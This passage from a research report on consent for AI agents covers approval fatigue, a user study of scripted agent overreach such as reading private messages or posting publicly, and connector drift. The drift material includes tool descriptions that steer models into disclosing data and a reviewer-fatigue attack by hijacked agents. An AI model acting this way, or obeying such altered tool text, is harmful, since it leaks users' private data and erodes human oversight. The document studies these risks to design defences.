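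Practitioners' own accounts suggest that they pay selective attention to permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some may count less than careful reading as close attention. A third said they had become less careful over time.

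About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Focusing on the riskiest requests is sensible when there are too many to read, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine, like the invoice file, or when the user is in a hurry. One interviewee objected that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

Adding more permission prompts can reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so a system that asks five times may catch more harmful actions than one that asks 300 times. The paper modelled this effect but didn't test it on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. For example, a hijacked agent could make many harmless requests before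 asking to send out private data.

Fatigue also affects software that learns from users. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect haste or habit. A predictor like the one by Wu and colleagues could wrongly treat those approvals as a preference.

### Committing to a rule

Writing rules in advance should avoid some of these problems, because people can do it once and without time pressure. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting mail, travelling to the airport and finishing trip plans.

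The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. The prompts used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved.

One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 people had a model reviewer, which let 8 actions run and referred the other 10 to the user. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

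| | Approval per action | Model review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval per action and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the difference from approval per action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

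The comparison with model review provides little evidence about how a reviewer would perform if it decided alone. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so people made the final decision on those actions in the model-review group too.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and people approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

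The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Approval per action | Model review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
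| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, so approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone who approves travel insurance, for example, may want it. Some approvals are harder to explain. In 56 cases, people got a prompt under an "ask" rule for a kind of action they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but they weren't asked why.

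It is also unclear why people who wrote rules approved more. Those who had chosen "never" got no prompts for the actions it covered, which removed some cautious people from the approval rates. But this can't explain the overall result, which includes the actions that rules decided automatically: 60% of overreach went through in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action. People who had set rules may have assumed that whatever still reached them was acceptable, but the experiment didn't test this.

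None of the assigned tasks required private information, so choosing "never" would have blocked both private-data actions without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Another 2 chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of 46 prompts to read bank transactions or private messages.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because people couldn't know what the assistant would need. A real assistant might need to find a payment the next day, and "never" would prevent that. Still, most people who chose "ask" gave the assistant access when prompted. Reading the data didn't disclose it to another person, but the public post about travelling did disclose something. People who saw the prompt for that post under an "ask" rule approved it almost half the time.

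This was one short simulation with a fixed script and no real money or messages at risk, so people may have approved more freely than they would at home. The designs also differed in when people decided and how many prompts they saw, so the result can't be attributed to writing rules alone. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among those who joined before then. The four broad categories may also have led people to choose "ask" more often than they would have with narrower rules. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

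A real product would have another source of error, because software has to decide which rule covers which tool. Yan built a classifier for this, which uses a language model to read a tool's name, description and expected inputs. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many of them deliberately difficult, it identified the main type of action for 90.0% but matched all the human labels for types of action for only 69.0%.

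When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but 7% of the other tools then led to an unnecessary prompt or block. The classifier also doesn't receive the inputs to each call, so it can't distinguish an email to the venue from an email to a stranger. These errors didn't affect the experiment, because Yan had assigned every action to a category by hand, but in everyday use they would weaken even a well-chosen rule.

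Programmers do set rules, but often very permissive ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about 48% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that in practice allow almost any command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users allow more as they gain experience. They may have learned to trust the agent or grown tired of permission prompts. Matt Robb also set a broad rule when he chose "Allow Always" for Muse, though he expected to be asked again before a sale.

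### An experiment in everyday use

These studies don't show how well people would spot a rare leak of their own data after weeks of ordinary use. Yan suggests longer trials with real consequences and more specific rules, and Hossain and colleagues suggest varying how often unsafe requests appear. A field experiment could combine these ideas.

A study to test this would recruit people who already use an agent with their own mail and files, and who agree to occasional tests over two months. Researchers would randomly assign them to ordinary prompts, prompts that state the data, the recipient and the combined effect, narrow rules written in advance, or a model reviewer. In each test, the software would insert a disclosure that the user's task didn't call for, such as attaching a medical letter to a reply about a party. Approving it would send nothing. Tests would make up one in 20 requests for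 some people and one in 500 for others.

Attention, comprehension and commitment each need their own measure. Right after a person responds to a prompt, researchers could check attention by asking what it said, and comprehension by asking who would have received which data. These questions would make people more careful with later prompts, so each person should answer them only once, near the end of the study. To check commitment, researchers could ask people to mark any unwanted disclosures in a log of what their agent shared, then see whether each person's rules had allowed them. Researchers would also need to count blocked tasks and time spent, since people could prevent every leak by refusing every request.

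If each person saw one test disclosure, the experiment would need about 390 people per group to detect a rise in refusals from 40% to 50% by the usual statistical standards. A company with millions of users could recruit that many.

If people with clear prompts still refused most of the rare test disclosures in the eighth week, that would strongly support letting users decide. If refusals fell sharply however the prompts were worded, designers would have to save prompts for very few decisions and rely more on narrowing access or controlling data flows. A model reviewer would have to do better than people both at disclosures people disagree about, such as telling a venue about an operation, and at commands almost everyone would refuse.

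## Can a permission given once stay valid?

A user who understands a permission request when they approve it can still be allowing something different a month later. A connector's developer runs the server that supplies its tools, and can add tools, reword their descriptions or pass data to another company while the user's settings stay the same.

### Six weeks of changes

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that, of 2,517 connectors already live on Claude and ChatGPT, 931 (37%) changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June 2026.

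| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools with different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model instructions | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained the power to write | 21 |

Between May and July, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number of tools that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked "destructive" rose from none to 4. Someone who connected Dropbox in May to look up a contract had a connector with all 24 tools by July.

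PromptArmor also counted no permission scopes for Dropbox at the start of the study and 8 at the end. These counts may reflect what the listing declared more than what the connector could access. The connector already had tools that could write at the start, so it must have had some access to users' files. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* had also listed seven scopes for ChatGPT's Dropbox app in April, before the study began.

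PromptArmor's study covers only what connectors are listed as able to do. It reports no case of a change leading to a leak, and an agent may never call a new tool, or may have to ask first. PromptArmor also sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if the changes look alarming. Its headline figure, a change every nine minutes, covers both directories, and nobody uses more than a small part of either. The 21 read-only connectors that gained the ability to write were fewer than 1% of the total.

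Still, some change would probably have affected an ordinary user. If a person had five connectors, each with an independent 37% chance of changing in six weeks, the chance that at least one changed would be about 90%.

### Different behaviour under the same scopes

A new tool needs a new scope only if existing scopes don't cover it. PromptArmor found about 20 new tools for every new scope. This suggests that many of the tools relied on access users had already granted, although one new scope can cover several new tools.

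Scopes also limit only what an agent can do in a service, such as which bookings it can see or change, and not what information it sends to the service. Suppose the party's host has connected a venue-booking site whose tool for changing a booking takes a booking number and a new date. The developer then adds an optional field for the reason and, in its description, asks for "any details that help our staff". The next time the assistant moves the date, it reads the new description and mentions the surgery in that field. The server accepts the same token as before. If the host had set the tool to "Always allow", no prompt would appear.

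PromptArmor gives a similar example of a tool that used to request an email address and now requests a name, address and phone number. A tool's description can also affect when the model calls it. In another PromptArmor example, the description changes from "do not call when data is sensitive" to "call every time".

A connector's instructions can affect more of what an agent does than a tool's description can. ChatGPT added a field that lets a connector's developer write directly into the text the model works from, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. Most used it to make their own tools work better. The developer of the Aleph connector used it to have agents submit feedback whenever a tool returned wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with, but doesn't report that it did.

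This resembles prompt injection because text from outside steers the model. But the text comes from a company the user chose to connect, usually for an ordinary business reason, so an attack filter may not flag it.

A standing permission can also remove a later check. In Claude Cowork's automatic mode, Anthropic reviews each action for safety but doesn't screen connector tools the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. The host's setting for the old booking tool would therefore exempt the new version from review too. The developer decides whether to mark the tool as destructive, and may see no reason to mark one that changes a date.

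### Other companies that receive the data

Users can also be wrong about which services a connector calls. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory. It flagged 386 tools, in 189 connectors, that appear to call a second AI service. The largest groups of these tools generate content, search a customer's data, or summarize that data and answer questions about it.

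According to PromptArmor, for example, Zoom's tool for searching meetings may send a query to any of 12 subprocessors (companies that handle data on Zoom's behalf) and use any of 10 model families.

The figure of 189 is an estimate. PromptArmor assessed how likely each tool was to use another AI service, and doesn't report tracing any data to one. It also sells a service that tells companies which tools use other AI services.

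Suppose a user asks Claude to find the video call in which they discussed their recovery from surgery. They would expect Anthropic and Zoom to see the request, but probably not a third company that supplies Zoom with a model. The recording may not be a new disclosure, since Zoom already holds it and may process it with the same model for its own AI features. But the query Claude writes is a new disclosure, and it may include details from the user's mailbox that Zoom never had.

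In Nissenbaum's terms, the user judged the data flow with the wrong recipient in mind. A contract may stop the third company from using the data for its own purposes, and some users would then not object. Others would want to know how long the company keeps the data or whether it trains models on it, and PromptArmor warns that these practices can differ between subprocessors. Anthropic tells users that connected services process data on their own infrastructure under their own terms. If a business has set Claude to run only in the United States, a connected service can still process the business's data elsewhere.

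Data flow controls don't solve this by themselves. If a tool's description names only Zoom, GAAP would ask the user only about Zoom. Zoom could also switch to another company's model without changing the tool, so comparing old and new tool lists wouldn't reveal the switch.

### Taking a permission back

A user who learns of a change may want to withdraw the permission. Michael and Roesner found no way in Claude Cowork to revoke access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could end the access for good only through their operating system, if it allowed that, or by uninstalling the app.

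Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, a guide to running Claude Desktop through other companies' platforms, also describes folders as attached to a session. Administrators can limit which folders people attach, but this doesn't let users withdraw a permission they have already given. Anthropic's Chrome extension does, with a page where users can see which sites they have chosen to always allow and revoke that permission.

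Of the 21 research designs Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six, including Progent, AC4A and GAAP, clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. MiniScope and one other allow changes only between sessions, which is little help during a long one. Two more, including AirGapAgent, update their rules from the user's answers but don't let the user prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that such systems are built on the assumption that a single decision applies to all future circumstances. They found commercial agents better on this point, though Cowork's folders are an exception.

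Connectors are easier to disconnect. Anthropic deletes its copy of the tokens when a user disconnects one, but the connected service may keep its own record of what it allowed. *Disconnect from Claude*, a guide from the pricing software company PriceLabs, explains that disconnecting in Claude stops new calls but leaves the read or write permissions in PriceLabs unchanged. A user who later reconnects might assume they are starting from scratch.

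Switching off access at the service may not work immediately either. When an administrator deactivates a connector, the change takes effect the next time the connector authenticates, according to Smartsheet's *MCP Connector Controls in Admin Center, now generally available!* (2026).

Neither step takes back what the agent has already read. Anthropic logs the inputs and results of tool calls, so deleting a token doesn't delete the logged copies of emails that Claude opened with it. The company that runs the agent may also have made a lasting copy. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* distinguishes connectors that fetch data on request from "Knowledge" connectors, which index it. The first kind leaves no index to delete, but the conversation may still quote the data. The venue's manager will also still know about the surgery, whatever the host changes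 in the assistant's settings. Revocation limits future disclosures, so it helps most when the user acts before the agent has read much.

### What the rules require now

The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduced step-by-step consent requests, which are triggered only when an operation needs an additional scope. A new tool that works with the scopes already granted therefore doesn't trigger a request.

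Under the July 2026 version, an application can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed, and each list carries a hint about how long it stays fresh. But Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change in that version that requires the application to tell the user or ask for consent again. The specification also only recommends sending the notices, since GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes it as saying that servers which support them "SHOULD" send one. Some applications have ignored the notices. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user reported that a newly added tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted.

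The main vendors add their own rules. The table summarizes them for connectors that run on a developer's server.

| What the developer changes | Claude's directory | ChatGPT's public directory | Custom connector approved for a ChatGPT workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool | No new review required | Available after automated checks | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| Changes a description or inputs | No new review required | Old version stays until the new one passes | Old version stays until an administrator accepts the new one |
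| Changes only the code behind a tool | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

Anthropic's guidance for developers, *Manage your listing after publishing*, doesn't require them to resubmit a connector when they change its tools, although a reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown in the directory. A July version also said there was "no scheduled re-review". A "Verified" checkmark means that a connector met Anthropic's requirements at the time of review. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave, which is difficult for someone who sees only the assistant's answers.

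OpenAI used to be stricter about updates to published plugins. In August 2026, the developer jbrodriguez complained in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that a small change to a tool description wasn't showing up in ChatGPT. The reply was that ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot, so the developer had to submit a new version. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans published servers daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks.

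If OpenAI enforced its older rule during PromptArmor's study, many of the ChatGPT changes had passed a review. But a review checks whether a tool meets the company's policies. It can't show that someone who connected Dropbox to find files also wants an agent that can delete them.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. If Robb's "Allow Always" had ended with the keyboard sale, it would at least not have covered the next sale. Expiry also removes connectors people have forgotten about. But an expiry date doesn't depend on whether a connector has changed, so a user may have to renew an unchanged connector and then go weeks without hearing about one that changed the next day. A scheduled task can also fail overnight if nobody is there to renew its access. Vendors tend to treat that as a fault, and OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* advises developers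 to set up refresh tokens to avoid it.

PromptArmor's figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests different policies would produce for someone with ten connectors, assuming the connectors are typical and the rates from those six weeks hold all year.

| When the software asks again | Requests per year |
|---|---|
| Every 30 days | About 120 |
| Every 90 days | About 40 |
| After any change, with six weeks of changes in one request per connector | About 32 |
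| When a read-only connector gains the power to write | Fewer than 1 |

The last policy takes little effort because it catches so few changes. It would have missed most of the changes to Dropbox, which already had write access in May. It would also miss the booking tool's new field and a connector's instructions to the model, either of which could cause a disclosure. A better policy would also require renewed permission for new inputs that call for personal data, new recipients and new outbound channels. PromptArmor's totals don't show how often those changes occur.

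Software could partly detect such changes from existing labels. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires developers to label any tool that reaches the public internet, including read-only ones such as web search. However, the label comes from the developer's server, and OpenAI lists labels that don't match a tool's behaviour among the common reasons for rejecting a submission.

Another remedy is to lock a connector to the version someone reviewed. ChatGPT does this for a workspace's custom connectors with a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs. When an administrator refreshes the snapshot, new actions start switched off and ChatGPT shows what changed in existing ones. However, calls can fail when the server no longer matches the snapshot. ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators that a connector needs review, so they may find out only when a colleague complains. Useful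 corrections to a tool's description also have to wait for the next refresh.

A snapshot preserves only a tool's definition. For public connectors, OpenAI stores that definition but not the server's code, and calls go to the live server. The booking site could therefore start sending customers' details to a marketing company without changing any text that the model or a reviewer sees. To keep the code from changing too, someone other than the developer would have to run it, which isn't practical for a service like Dropbox that holds the data itself.

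Comparing tool lists disrupts the user less than freezing them, because the connector keeps working, but a person still has to read the comparison. Zscaler's connector gained 122 tools on one day in June, and few people would check them all. Companies can give the job to specialists, but the specialists need to know when a connector has changed. Dartmouth's rule depends on this, because it lets others install a connector after a single review unless the connector's scope changes.

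Any of these remedies can make approval fatigue worse. Audiense, which makes a connector for its audience reports, tells customers who tire of Claude's permission requests to switch from "Always ask" to "Always allow". A company that asks people to renew consent too often may push them towards settings that let the agent act without asking.

Leaving new tools off until they are needed would avoid some of this. ChatGPT's workspace administrators already have this option, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. If individual users had it too, someone who only searches Dropbox would never have to consider its new tools for deleting files. The first time a task needed one of those tools, the request to turn it on would come with a reason. This setting would not catch a change to an existing tool's description, so the new description would also have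 to be compared with the old one.

### Testing whether renewed consent helps

PromptArmor's counts don't show what happened to users' data after a connector changed, so they can't establish whether interrupting users about such changes is worthwhile. With users' agreement, Anthropic or OpenAI could use their own records to compare how often people reported unwanted disclosures before and after connectors gained tools or inputs. They could also check connectors that stayed the same over that period to see how much the rate changes anyway. If the rate changed by about the same amount in both groups, there would be little reason to interrupt users.

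A company could test permission requests by randomly assigning users to get no notice of a change, a notice of every change, or a request only when a connector could disclose more data or reach new recipients. Some requests should be for connectors that haven't changed. If people renewed permission for those about as often as they accepted a real expansion, the requests would be adding clicks without prompting much judgement.

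A difference in those rates wouldn't be enough to show that renewed consent helps, since people might refuse harmless changes. Researchers would also need to ask some users, away from the request and with time to think, whether they wanted the new capability, then compare their answers with what they had clicked. They should also count failed tasks and users who switched to "Always allow". Renewed consent would have helped if users refused mainly the changes they didn't want and had fewer unwanted disclosures afterwards, without approving other requests more carelessly.
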